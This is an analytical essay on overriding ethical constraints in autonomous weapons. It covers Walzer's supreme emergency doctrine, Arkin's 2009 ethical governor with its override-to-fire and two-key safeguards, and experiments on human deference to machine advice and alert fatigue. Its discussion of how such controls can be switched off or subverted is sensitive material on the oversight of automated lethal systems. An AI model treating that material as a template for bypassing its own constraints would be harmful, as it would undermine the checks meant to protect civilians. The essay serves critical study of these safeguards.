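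Rawls reached a similar conclusion in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought Britain could justify bombing cities at least until the Soviet Union had beaten off the first German assault in late 1941, and perhaps until the German surrender at Stalingrad in February 1943. He stressed that a Nazi victory would have endangered civilised life everywhere, and constitutional democracy in particular, whereas Walzer would allow the exemption even for a single threatened community. Even with half a century of hindsight, Rawls could not date the end of the emergency to within a year, and a leader in the middle of a war would find it harder to tell when it had ended.

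### Why the leader should feel guilty

Walzer had already argued in *Political Action* (1973) that a person can act rightly and still be guilty. He describes a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings that will explode within a day, and the politician's officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. He orders it, although he believes that torture is always wrong and said so throughout his campaign. Walzer says the politician now has dirty hands, because he has committed a crime against the prisoner even though he did what his office required.

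Walzer points out that the politician's guilt has to rest on the belief that he really did wrong. A utilitarian might welcome the guilt as useful, since people who feel it hesitate before breaking good rules. But a politician who thought his guilt was merely useful would believe himself innocent and have no reason to feel it.

Walzer illustrates this with a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he is a killer. If the execution is just, the trick spares innocent men a painful feeling. But if a soldier thinks the prisoner is innocent and still takes comfort from the blanks, he cannot hold that belief very seriously. Two people who must both approve before a weapon fires could take the same false comfort if each tells himself that the other decided.

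A leader who admits his guilt also shows the public that he still accepts the rule he broke, so he is less likely to break it casually next time. But Walzer thinks private anguish is not enough. He criticises the sociologist Max Weber's ideal of a politician who suffers inwardly for his necessary crimes, because such a man decides for himself how much to suffer and may be a hypocrite. Walzer prefers the example of Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists accept execution for the killings they commit. A penalty makes people ask how serious the crime was. However, hardly anyone is in a position to punish a head of government.

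Britain's treatment of Harris was a poor substitute for punishment. Unlike other well-known commanders, he received no peerage. When Walzer wrote, Westminster Abbey had a plaque for the dead of Fighter Command but none for the bomber crews, who suffered far heavier losses. Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong, but Walzer thinks this refusal of honours at least did a little to reaffirm the rules. He also thinks Harris and his men had a fair complaint, because they had done what their leaders asked. Most of the bombing under Harris had no justification, so strictly his was not a case of dirty hands.

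*The Problem of Dirty Hands*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Walzer set a much lower threshold for breaking moral rules in 1973 than in 1977. In the 1973 essay, the threat of bombs in apartment buildings was enough, and winning an important election could even justify a corrupt deal. The 1977 book requires something close to catastrophe. An officer who overrides a weapon's constraints to save a village might appeal to the earlier standard, but he could not meet the later one, which is Walzer's standard for war.

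### Objections

Walzer does not think that a person may kill an innocent bystander to save his own life. Yet he allows a community to kill innocent people to save itself in a supreme emergency, and he admits he is not sure he can explain the difference. He recognizes that the number of lives saved cannot explain it, because a large nation would then have more right to kill than a small one. He suggests instead that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but not in one where conquerors enslave or massacre whole peoples. Daniel Statman and Christopher Toner are among the philosophers who doubt that this exemption for communities is coherent.

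Walzer returned to the subject at the United States Air Force Academy in November 1988. *Emergency ethics* (Walzer, 1988) put more weight on the survival of a community from one generation to the next. This helps to explain why the community's destruction would be so terrible, but not why civilians of another country should die to prevent it.

The threshold is also a problem, because dangers to a country grow by degrees, while Walzer would have civilians lose their protection all at once when the danger reaches a certain point. He could reply that a high threshold is safer than a sliding scale, even if nobody can say exactly where it lies. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer against the charge of inconsistency, arguing that the exemption is narrow and fits with his pluralism about morality and his doubts about what abstract philosophy can settle. This defence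 is fair, but it does not give a leader a principle for deciding a hard case.

In *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* (2004), C. A. J. Coady complains of a bias towards states. Walzer calls the British raids terrorism and excuses the early ones, but he condemns terrorism by groups without a state. If Britain could kill civilians to escape destruction, a stateless people facing massacre should have the same excuse. Walzer can partly accept this, because he speaks of political communities and not only of states. But many more armed groups would then claim the exemption, so Coady thinks it better to deny it to everyone. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Jeremy Waldron asks whether our enemies could use the exemption against us. Walzer intends it for the side fighting a just war, but both sides usually claim to be fighting one.

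Brian Orend agrees that leaders may feel driven to such acts, but in *Is There a Supreme Emergency Exemption?* (2005) he denies that the acts are justified. He sees a supreme emergency as a moral tragedy where the leader wrongs enemy civilians if he attacks and his own people if he doesn't. *Pacifism, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Tragedy* (Parkin 2014) applies the same idea to war itself. If a leader can prevent a disaster only by fighting a modern war, he acts unjustifiably whether or not he fights, though we may have reason to excuse him. Walzer comes close to this position when he calls the leader a murderer, but he also says that the leader must act. The difference between justifying and excusing an act matters for anyone designing a weapon, because a government could write a justification into its procedures in advance, while an excuse applies to a particular person for what he has already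 done.

Absolutists think leaders should never break the laws of war, even in a supreme emergency. Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Oxford's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree in 1956 because she held that killing the innocent as a means to an end is always murder. Rawls thought the absolute prohibition in Catholic teaching was intelligible but incompatible with a statesman's duties. Walzer says that most people could not accept justice if it meant their community's destruction. He is probably right, but an absolutist can agree and still think that killing the innocent is wrong.

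Other critics think the exemption is unnecessary. Alex Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, argues that the rule of proportionality already gives leaders enough room to act without targeting civilians. When the danger is grave, destroying a lawful target brings a larger military advantage, so an attacker may accept more harm to civilians nearby. This would have been little help to Britain in 1940, when its bombers could rarely hit a lawful target. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, also sees no need for special rules and thinks a supreme emergency makes a leader's hands no dirtier than war already does. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if supreme emergencies exist as Walzer describes them, every situation that justifies war should be one. Either supreme emergencies are then more common than Walzer believes, or justified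 wars are much rarer.

The most serious practical worry is that leaders will declare emergencies too readily. Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" in 1939, when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. Walzer thinks he was exaggerating. Britain laid the mines in April 1940, Germany invaded Norway, and Germany's ore supply was safe for the rest of the war. Churchill also kept bombing cities for almost three years after recognising that there were other ways to win.

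The public could not restrain Churchill because the government never openly admitted that it was targeting civilians. Opinion surveys as late as 1944 found that most Britons believed the raids struck only military targets. Walzer relies on strict conditions and a leader's conscience, and neither stopped Churchill in time. A genuine supreme emergency may still be possible, but this record is a good reason to make the laws of war hard to override.

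### From a campaign to a single attack

Arkin and colleagues cite Walzer in support of an override that an operator and his superior could use on one weapon. Walzer's conditions rarely fit a decision at that level. In the earlier example of the commander whose munition will not strike rocket launchers beside a full hospital, the danger may be imminent, because the launchers could destroy his battalion that night, but losing a battalion is not the enslavement or extermination of a people. The commander could also move his troops or wait for the column to leave, and he is badly placed to judge whether his country has other ways to survive.

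Suppose instead that one launcher carries a nuclear missile and its crew is about to fire it at a capital city. The danger is now both imminent and catastrophic. But the launcher is a lawful target, and the expected deaths in the hospital would probably not be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying it. The commander may then need to switch off a constraint that is stricter than the law, but he does not need Walzer's argument to justify the strike.

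A leader needs the supreme emergency argument only for attacks that remain unlawful however great the danger, above all deliberate attacks on civilians. It is hard to think of one drone strike on civilians that would save a nation. Killing an enemy ruler's family might frighten him into peace, but it could just as easily lead him to take revenge. A single strike would be a worse gamble than the British one, which at least involved a long campaign against a whole country.

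Precise weapons also make it harder to claim that no lawful means is left. Bomber Command attacked cities because it could not reliably hit anything smaller. A munition that can recognise a rocket launcher can attack one, so a government that wanted to use it against civilians would have to explain why attacking military targets could not work.

A campaign order could come closer to meeting the conditions. For example, a small country without allies might see its army collapse while the enemy is already exterminating people in the districts it holds. The government, believing that only attacks on the enemy's cities can stop this, might order its drone units to remove the constraint that protects residential areas. The danger would be grave and imminent enough for Walzer, but the government would still need good evidence that the attacks would work. The British example is discouraging, since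 Cherwell and others expected bombing to break German morale, but Germany fought on until Allied armies had overrun it.

The order would also need an early review date, because the justification ends as soon as another way to survive appears. In July 1942, Churchill could have halted the raids before the next night's bombers took off. A government that has sent out drones with no communications link cannot call them back if an ally enters the war an hour later. Drone operators could not check whether the emergency was real and, like Harris's crews, would rely on their leaders' judgement. Using drones would not relieve those leaders of guilt unless a machine could bear it for them.

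## How an override can be built into an autonomous weapon

If leaders may sometimes break the laws of war, or if a constraint may be stricter than the law, engineers have to decide whether a weapon should let its users fire anyway. The most detailed published design for such an override dates from 2009, when Arkin and colleagues described it at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The US Army Research Office funded the project. They had prototyped part of the design in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. They wrote the prototype's rules by hand as logical formulas and did not recommend opaque machine learning for the parts that apply those rules.

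*Machine Ethics*, an overview of attempts to give machines moral rules, calls Arkin's work the earliest proposal for a practical ethical governor for robots. Arkin later told Robohub, a robotics website, that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care. The group therefore extended its work on governors beyond the army project, but this is not evidence that any armed force or later research team has adopted the override to fire.

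### From sensor data to permission to fire

The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe a later, two-stage version in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*.

In the first stage, the software turns sensor readings, the mission plan and outside intelligence into simple statements about the situation. In the earlier example of rocket launchers parked beside a hospital, these might be "target identified", "target inside the permitted area" and "target near a medical facility". The software produces new statements each time it evaluates a possible attack, so the result can change when a vehicle moves.

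In the second stage, the software compares the statements with its constraints. Each constraint is a short record of whether the rule forbids or requires an attack, whether it comes from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and whether it is active. The record also contains an explanation for people and a logical formula for the computer. A forbidding constraint blocks an attack when its formula is true. An obligating constraint, which always comes from the rules of engagement, requires an attack, for example on any enemy convoy in a certain area.

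The software then works through a fixed sequence:

1. It considers an attack only if people have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and if military necessity exists.
2. If it cannot identify the target with enough certainty, the weapon does not attack.
3. If even one forbidding constraint applies, the weapon does not attack, and the governor reports which constraint was responsible so that the robot or its commander can make another plan.
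4. If no obligating constraint applies, the weapon does not attack. One is enough.
5. It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the weapon does not attack.
6. Otherwise it attacks.

Because the prohibitions come first, an order to destroy rocket launchers can never outweigh the rule about hospitals. The proportionality check in step 5 is cruder. The 2009 prototype rated targets from one to five for military importance and sorted the expected civilian harm into four levels. A target rated one justified no civilian harm, and a target rated five justified even the highest level. The researchers made these values up for demonstration. On a real weapon, whoever set the values would be deciding in advance,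 for every future attack, how much civilian harm was justified, a judgment the law assigns to a commander considering a particular target.

The governor's answer ends up in a single variable called permission to fire, which is either true or false.

### Reversing the governor's answer

The override acts on this variable. Arkin and colleagues set out the four possible cases:

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result |
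|---|---|---|
| False (do not fire) | Off | False: the weapon cannot fire |
| False (do not fire) | On | True: the weapon can fire, against the governor's recommendation |
| True (permission to fire) | Off | True: the weapon can fire, as its orders oblige it to |
| True (permission to fire) | On | False: the weapon cannot fire |

Logicians call this function an exclusive or. Its result is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If G is the governor's setting and O is the override, the final permission is G ⊕ O. The permission matches the governor's setting when the override is off and is the opposite when the override is on. Turning on the override can therefore either permit firing or prevent it, depending on the governor's current setting.

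This is harmless if the governor's setting stays the same, but the governor keeps re-evaluating the situation. Arkin and colleagues do not discuss what happens when the setting changes while an override is on, so the consequence can only be inferred from their table. Suppose the governor forbids an attack on the launchers because of the hospital, and the commander and his superior switch on the override. Before the munition dives, the column drives off along an empty road. The hospital constraint no longer applies, so the governor changes its setting from false to true. The override is still on and reverses this too, so the weapon is blocked just when the attack becomes lawful, and the commander has to switch the override off before it can fire.

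The same table is more dangerous in the other direction. Suppose the governor permits an attack on vehicles on the open road, and the operator stops it because he suspects that they are an aid convoy. The munition keeps following them, and they park beside the hospital. The governor now forbids an attack, but the operator's override is still on, so the result is true and his emergency stop now permits the munition to fire next to the hospital. He could set the override without a second person's approval because he was using it to stop an attack.

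Arkin and colleagues may not have intended this. In their text, the operator who stops an attack sets the permission variable to false, and if the software kept it false, this problem could not occur. An override that expired after one trigger pull would also help, but not completely, because two people need time to enter their codes and the governor's output might change in the meantime.

Giving each override its own signal would be safer. If G is the governor's permission to fire, F is an override to fire and S is an override to stop, the final permission could be (G or F) and not S. A stop would then always block the weapon, whatever the governor's setting, and an override to fire could never block a lawful attack. The override to fire would still have to expire quickly, because otherwise it could also release the weapon against the next target.

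### Switching off a single constraint

Arkin and colleagues also describe a narrower override, in which the operator removes one or more constraints at his discretion. They treat it as part of the same procedure, but its effect is quite different from that of reversing the permission variable.

If the commander deactivates only the 200-metre rule around the hospital, the governor goes through the whole sequence again without it. If a bus full of civilians then stops beside the launchers, the check on civilian harm can still block the attack. The weapon still needs an identified target and an order that obliges it to attack. If the commander reverses the permission variable instead, he releases the weapon from all of these checks at once, including ones he did not object to.

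The governor can also set the variable to false for several reasons. It might have found a constraint that forbids the attack, a lack of orders, an uncertain identification or excessive civilian harm, and a single true-or-false variable does not show which. A commander who thinks he is correcting an overcautious rule about hospitals might therefore also be authorising an attack on something that the software could not identify. If he instead deactivates one constraint, he has to specify what he disagrees with.

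The narrower override also fits how states write waivers. The Second Protocol on cultural property lifts the protection of a particular church while the enemy uses it for military purposes, and every other rule stays in force. An engineer could copy this by tying a deactivation to one target and making it lapse when the target moves or after a few minutes.

However, the design lets the operator remove any prohibition in the same way, even one that nobody may lawfully waive, such as the ban on killing prisoners. The constraint records could easily include another field showing whether the law allows a waiver, on what conditions and by whom. Where the law allows no waiver, the software should not show the operator a box to tick.

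### Two keys, a warning and a report

Arkin and colleagues add several safeguards to the override to fire. The best known is the two-key rule, which they adapted from a 2007 set of American safety principles for unmanned systems. Two authorised people must each send a separate coded message, in the right order, and neither message may originate on the weapon itself. The rule protects against a slip of the hand, a fault in the weapon's computer, and a soldier acting alone in anger, but not against two key holders who agree to commit a crime.

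Before the override takes effect, the operator must also review the constraints he is about to violate. The screen displays each one with an explanation of why the attack would breach it and, where available, the opinions of ethics experts on similar cases. He can ask for more detail, including a restatement of the relevant law. He must then acknowledge each violation by ticking it off separately.

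A further warning appears when the operator is about to fire. Arkin and colleagues call this a "two-trigger" pull. The system briefly lists the violations and tells him if no order obliges him to attack. Only then can he fire, and by doing so he confirms again that he accepts responsibility. They recommend the same warning when a human controls the weapon directly. Their design assumes that people will read such warnings and take them seriously, which needs to be tested by experiment.

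Finally, the system records the override and immediately notifies military lawyers and "International Authorities". Arkin and colleagues expect a soldier to think harder about a possible crime if he knows that it will be reported at once. The 1954 cultural property convention provides a precedent by requiring a state to send written reasons, but a commander can delay a letter or leave things out of it, which he could not do with an automatic notice.

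Arkin and colleagues do not say which international authorities would be notified, and a government seems unlikely to agree to this in wartime. The notice might reveal where its forces are and could later be used as evidence against its own officers. A sealed record that an outside body could open after the war would probably be easier to accept, but it would deter people less.

All of these safeguards require a communications link. For a weapon without one, such as the drones near Bakhmut that Kokhanovskyy described, people would have to complete the whole procedure before launch and guess what the weapon would find.

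### Stopping an attack, and leaving out the override to fire

An override that stops an attack needs none of these safeguards. An operator may see a child run towards the target only a few seconds before the weapon strikes. If he needed his superior's agreement to stop it, the weapon would kill the child whenever the superior was slow to answer. A mistaken stop usually means a missed target, which the force can often attack again later.

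The difference in consequences is also why they suggest that it may be wise to leave the override to fire out of the weapon altogether. People could still change the constraints between missions. In this design, changing a constraint that comes from the laws of war also takes two keys, and operators would then have to accept in writing any such change made since their training. Leaving out the override would remove only the power to set a constraint aside during an attack, when people are under the most pressure and have the least time to check the law.

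Leaving out the override to fire is less of a military disadvantage than it seems. If the munition's hospital constraint is too strict and blocks a lawful attack, the commander can often use artillery or a piloted aircraft instead. People then choose and attack the target themselves, after some delay. The disadvantage is greater if the munition is the only weapon within reach. That can happen, but it is too narrow a case to justify a switch that could also release the weapon for a massacre. For most weapons, therefore, leaving out this override looks like the better choice.

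### Taliban fighters in a cemetery

A simulation of a 2006 incident, in which the American military declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery, shows how the whole procedure would work. An unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs flies along a set route. It detects enemy fighters gathered at a funeral, inside an area where its orders permit attacks. The aircraft's control software proposes to attack them, and the governor evaluates the proposal.

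The governor produces four relevant statements: the target is identified, it is inside the permitted area, it is a gathering of fighters, and it is near a cultural landmark. The constraint on cultural property forbids an attack when the target is identified and is near a cultural landmark. Both conditions are true, so the sequence ends at step 3, before the governor checks the mission's orders, which would have obliged the aircraft to attack. The governor sets the permission variable to false, and the aircraft continues its mission.

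To attack anyway under the 2009 design, the operator would read the explanation of the cultural property constraint and tick it off. He and his superior would each send a coded message. He would pull the trigger, see the warning and pull it again. Military lawyers would receive a notice.

The result would depend on the kind of override. If the operator had deactivated only the cultural property constraint, the governor would check the aircraft's orders, which require an attack on such gatherings, and then estimate the harm to civilians. The simulation rated targets in this area at two out of five, which allowed only a low level of harm. In its invented figures, a 500-pound bomb endangers civilians up to 2,000 feet away, but a Hellfire missile only up to 20 feet. If villagers had come to the funeral, the software would probably have rejected the bomb and might have rejected the missile too.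 If the operator had reversed the permission variable, the weapon could have fired without passing this check.

The constraint goes further than the treaties on cultural property, but the record lists the laws of war as the constraint's origin. The formula blocks attacks on the property and on people standing close to it, while the explanation for human readers mentions only attacks on the property. An operator blocked from attacking people near the property would not learn the reason from the explanation.

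In this respect the formula looks more like a rule of engagement. Arkin and colleagues tested the software using the real decision not to bomb as the correct answer, or "ground truth". But a military may hold its fire because of its own orders, the political cost of bombing a funeral, or doubts about who is there, so its restraint doesn't prove that an attack would have been illegal.

The attack might still have been illegal because a bomb could have killed civilian mourners, and the rule of proportionality protects them in a cemetery as it does anywhere else. In that case, a constraint about civilians would have been a better reason to block the attack than one about landmarks.

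The mistaken label matters because it sends the operator to the wrong authority. If the ban on firing near cemeteries is a rule of engagement, he only needs to ask his headquarters to lift it. But if the software presents that rule as a law of war, he will either give up a lawful attack or get used to overriding false warnings that an attack is illegal.

### What the feasibility test showed

Arkin and colleagues built and tested only the part of the responsibility advisor that runs before a mission. The user enters his name, military number and date of last training, and a server checks them, standing in for the military's information network. He chooses a mission that his commander has approved. He reads each obligation, with related cases from the news, and then any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility.

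In the test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and went through these steps for two scenarios, the cemetery and one taken from a video. In the video, an American helicopter crew fires on three men who are planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot is then told to kill the wounded man. The advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions for the cemetery, and the duties towards prisoners for the second scenario.

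The test showed that the program could find and display the rules its designers had stored for a mission. It did not involve soldiers or cover the override during a mission, with its two keys and second warning. Nobody measured whether the display changed anyone's decision, and Arkin and colleagues said they were still running experiments on whether users who see the advice obey the law more often than those who don't.

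The governor depends on accurate information about who is a fighter and what stands nearby. The scenarios could not test whether software can obtain this information, because the simulation supplied it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner admit that such accurate identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote, though they expected machines to surpass humans at it eventually. Target recognition has improved a great deal since, but a rule about hospitals still fails if the software mistakes a hospital for a warehouse. An override to fire does not solve this problem, because the governor does not block an attack when it has not detected the danger.

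### Andreas Matthias's objections

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the idea of an ethical governor is misleading and dangerous. He started with the comparison to Watt's steam engine, where the governor serves the owner, who doesn't want the engine to tear itself apart. An army, however, wants to win, and its robot's constraints can get in the way. Matthias thought that this clash of interests would make effective control impossible.

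He expanded on this in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012). He said that impartial rules will sometimes favour the enemy, so a military that programs its own weapons will choose an interpretation that favours itself. Outsiders could not find out, because the code is secret and only a few developers know what it will do. He wanted independent third parties to build the moral software and the public to be able to inspect it.

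Arkin is more hopeful about what armies want. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that a military mainly wants to win but also worries about war crimes charges, its soldiers' morale and the hostility of local people. It therefore trains its soldiers to obey the laws of war, and in his opinion it has the same reasons to constrain its robots. He has also argued that robots could report violations they observe, and that their presence alone might lead soldiers to commit fewer.

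These interests are real, but most of them depend on someone finding out that a constraint was relaxed. A government that controls both the code and the records can relax a constraint secretly and delete the evidence. Matthias is therefore right to ask for outside inspection, although publishing the code would show an enemy where to place launchers so that the weapon would not attack them. Independent inspectors bound to secrecy could check the constraints without revealing them.

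Matthias also complained that the governor confuses laws, just war principles, rules of engagement and moral rules. The cemetery constraint is a good example, since its designers labelled as law something stricter than the law. His own example in the interview is weaker. He cited rules of engagement from the Kosovo conflict, which protected civilian objects but made enemy aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets. He said these rules contradict each other, because the second would also cover an airliner. But the governor checks prohibitions first, so the ban on attacking civilian objects would prevail, provided the software recognised the airliner.

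Matthias's deepest objection was that the comparison with an engine leaves out dissent on grounds of conscience, because it suggests that acting morally means correcting deviations from a standard. In *Dignity and Dissent in Humans and Non-humans*, Matthias (2020) explains dissent through two soldiers who see the same man, agree that he is an enemy fighter and know the same rules, yet one of them may refuse to shoot because he thinks the war is unjust. A robot that refuses to fire because of a constraint is only applying values that its makers gave it.

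The best reply is that a governor, like a lock on an ammunition store, can be useful without a conscience, because it works as a filter that blocks certain attacks. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the Blog of the APA, supports this view. It argues that such machines are not moral agents and take their goals from people, so morality and legality are properties of the whole system of people and machines. The people in that system can still dissent, and the override to stop lets one of them act on that dissent immediately.

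This reply works for a governor that nobody can switch off, but the override to fire weakens it. In the interview, Matthias recalled soldiers in Nazi Germany and in the Arab Spring who saved lives by refusing to kill. A ruler who wants a crowd shot usually needs many soldiers to obey him, and any of them may refuse. If he used drones instead, their constraints would block him, but the 2009 override would let him lift those constraints once he had found two people willing to enter their codes.

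## Whether machine warnings improve the human decision

In the 2009 design, a machine must warn people before they can override a block. Arkin and colleagues had no evidence yet that the warning would change what people do. Later experiments show that people often change a decision about killing when a machine's advice contradicts it, even if the advice is random. Warnings therefore improve decisions only if the machine is right more often than the person it corrects, and right often enough that people keep reading the warnings.

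### What a warning is for

A warning can inform the operator, slow him down, or make him accept the decision as his own. Suppose a munition circling over rocket launchers sends the message "hospital 150 metres from target, patients probably inside". If the operator thought the hospital was empty, he has learned something important. To show that warnings inform people, researchers would have to compare operators who receive warnings with operators who don't, in cases where it is known whether the attack is lawful. If the warnings inform them, the warned operators should order fewer unlawful attacks without giving up many more lawful ones.

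An operator who already knew about the patients learns nothing from the warning, but the time he spends reading it may let his anger cool. Researchers could test this by giving another group a blank pause of the same length. If the pause worked as well, the text would be adding nothing. A delay alone may not make operators think, however, because people can tick boxes on a warning screen reflexively. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to the United Nations talks, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgement.

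The acknowledgement screens are meant to make operators take responsibility for the decision. To test whether they work, researchers could show all operators the same warning, ask only half to accept responsibility by name, and compare the two groups' choices. If the choices don't differ, the signature may still matter in court, but it hasn't improved the decision.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, but accepting responsibility could not protect him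 from bad information. He thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he would still leave the decision to a person. Such software could have helped only if some sensor had contradicted the others. Given the same intercepts and reports, it would probably have supported his decision to fire.

### How far people follow a machine's advice

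*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone warfare. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether the symbol had meant enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

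In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases. Their answers were right 72 per cent of the time at first, but 54 per cent after the robot had disagreed. In the second experiment, 423 people took part online. They reversed their answer 67 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. A humanlike appearance made little difference. People still reversed their answer 65 per cent of the time when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box, much as a weapon's console would.

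Participants could study the final image for as long as they liked. The robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Time and a sense of responsibility were not enough to stop people following a useless adviser, although without a comparison group we can't tell whether these conditions helped a little. In the first experiment, people who deferred to the robot were no more confident afterwards than before.

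These results do not show that deferring to machines is a mistake in general. Random advice will make a fairly good judge worse, but if the robot had been right nine times in ten, the same willingness to defer would have improved the results. People were less likely to reverse their judgment if they had first identified civilians than if they had first identified enemies, so advice to hold fire had more influence than advice to shoot. This is encouraging for an ethical governor, whose warnings all advise against firing.

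The experiments apply only partly to combat. The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task did not resemble real military procedures. Participants also had no reason to prefer either answer. A commander who asks for an override wants the launchers destroyed and already believes the software is wrong, so he is probably harder to persuade.

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing. People with the least experience of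 AI trusted it slightly too little. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. After adjustment for age, practice scores and knowledge of AI, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested AI as for one still in testing, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that training can reduce automation bias, although the cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways, and the researchers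 surveyed the two groups three years apart.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the trials seem to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The analysis covers five easy rounds per person, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets would have received such advice about 524 times, which is close to the reported total of 516 trials.

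Distrust of a machine can have terrible results. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while sailors reported that it was descending towards the ship.

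A governor's warning also concerns what the operator ought to do. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested moral advice on 62 American military cadets, each of whom had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets faced an imaginary war and chose among five options, from sacrificing every soldier to sacrificing every civilian. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which was to sacrifice every civilian. Thirty cadets moved towards this option, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, including 16 who returned to their original choice.

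The study had no group that answered the question again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds to please the researchers. Even so, the robot was as good at moving cadets towards sacrificing civilians as at moving them away from it. The earlier advice often lost its effect once cadets heard the opposite. An operator who reads a legal warning and then hears his superior urge him to fire may stop heeding the warning just as quickly.

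Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz tested a more emotional approach in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014). They asked people to order a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it had just built. When the robot protested and displayed distress, more people let the tower stand. But unlike sparing cans, sparing rocket launchers may lead to deaths. A display of distress also gives the operator no information about the law, so it might deter him from a lawful attack as easily as from an unlawful one.

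Holbrook and colleagues point to a more promising method. In an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals, other researchers reduced over-reliance on AI by making people think for themselves, for example by having them deliberate before they saw its advice. A weapon's console could likewise prompt the operator to record who he thinks is near the target, and why he wants to fire, before it displays the governor's reasons. This would slow him down by making him think, and might reveal a mistaken belief that the warning could then correct.

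### False alarms

How much a warning should influence the operator depends on how many lawful attacks the system flags by mistake. Suppose commanders propose 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are unlawful, and the system flags 90 per cent of the unlawful attacks and 10 per cent of the lawful ones. It would then flag 18 unlawful attacks and 98 lawful ones.

| | Unlawful attacks | Lawful attacks | Total |
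|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No warning | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 warnings, about 16 per cent, are correct. The system catches nine in ten unlawful attacks, but lawful attacks are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the warnings. If p is the share of attacks that are unlawful, d the share of unlawful attacks that the system detects, and f the share of lawful attacks that it flags by mistake, the share of warnings that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

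An operator will soon learn to expect false alarms. If his warnings are a random selection, there is a better than one in three chance that the first six will all be wrong. If he dismissed every warning, he would be right about 84 per cent of the time, but he would let through all 18 unlawful attacks that the system had flagged. A warning is still useful because it raises the chance that an attack is unlawful from 2 per cent to 16 per cent. But cancelling every flagged attack would stop 98 lawful ones, so he should treat a warning as a reason to look again, for example by asking for a current picture of the hospital.

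By the same calculation, reducing false alarms would improve the accuracy of warnings more than catching more unlawful attacks would. If the system caught every unlawful attack but still flagged 10 per cent of lawful ones, only 17 per cent of its warnings would be right. If it caught only 90 per cent of unlawful attacks, as before, but flagged just 1 per cent of lawful ones, about 65 per cent of its warnings would be right. Removing constraints stricter than the law, such as the cemetery rule, would therefore make the remaining warnings more credible.

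Hospitals have long faced this problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians dismissed between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. People who see many false or trivial warnings often stop paying attention to them, an effect called warning fatigue or alert fatigue.

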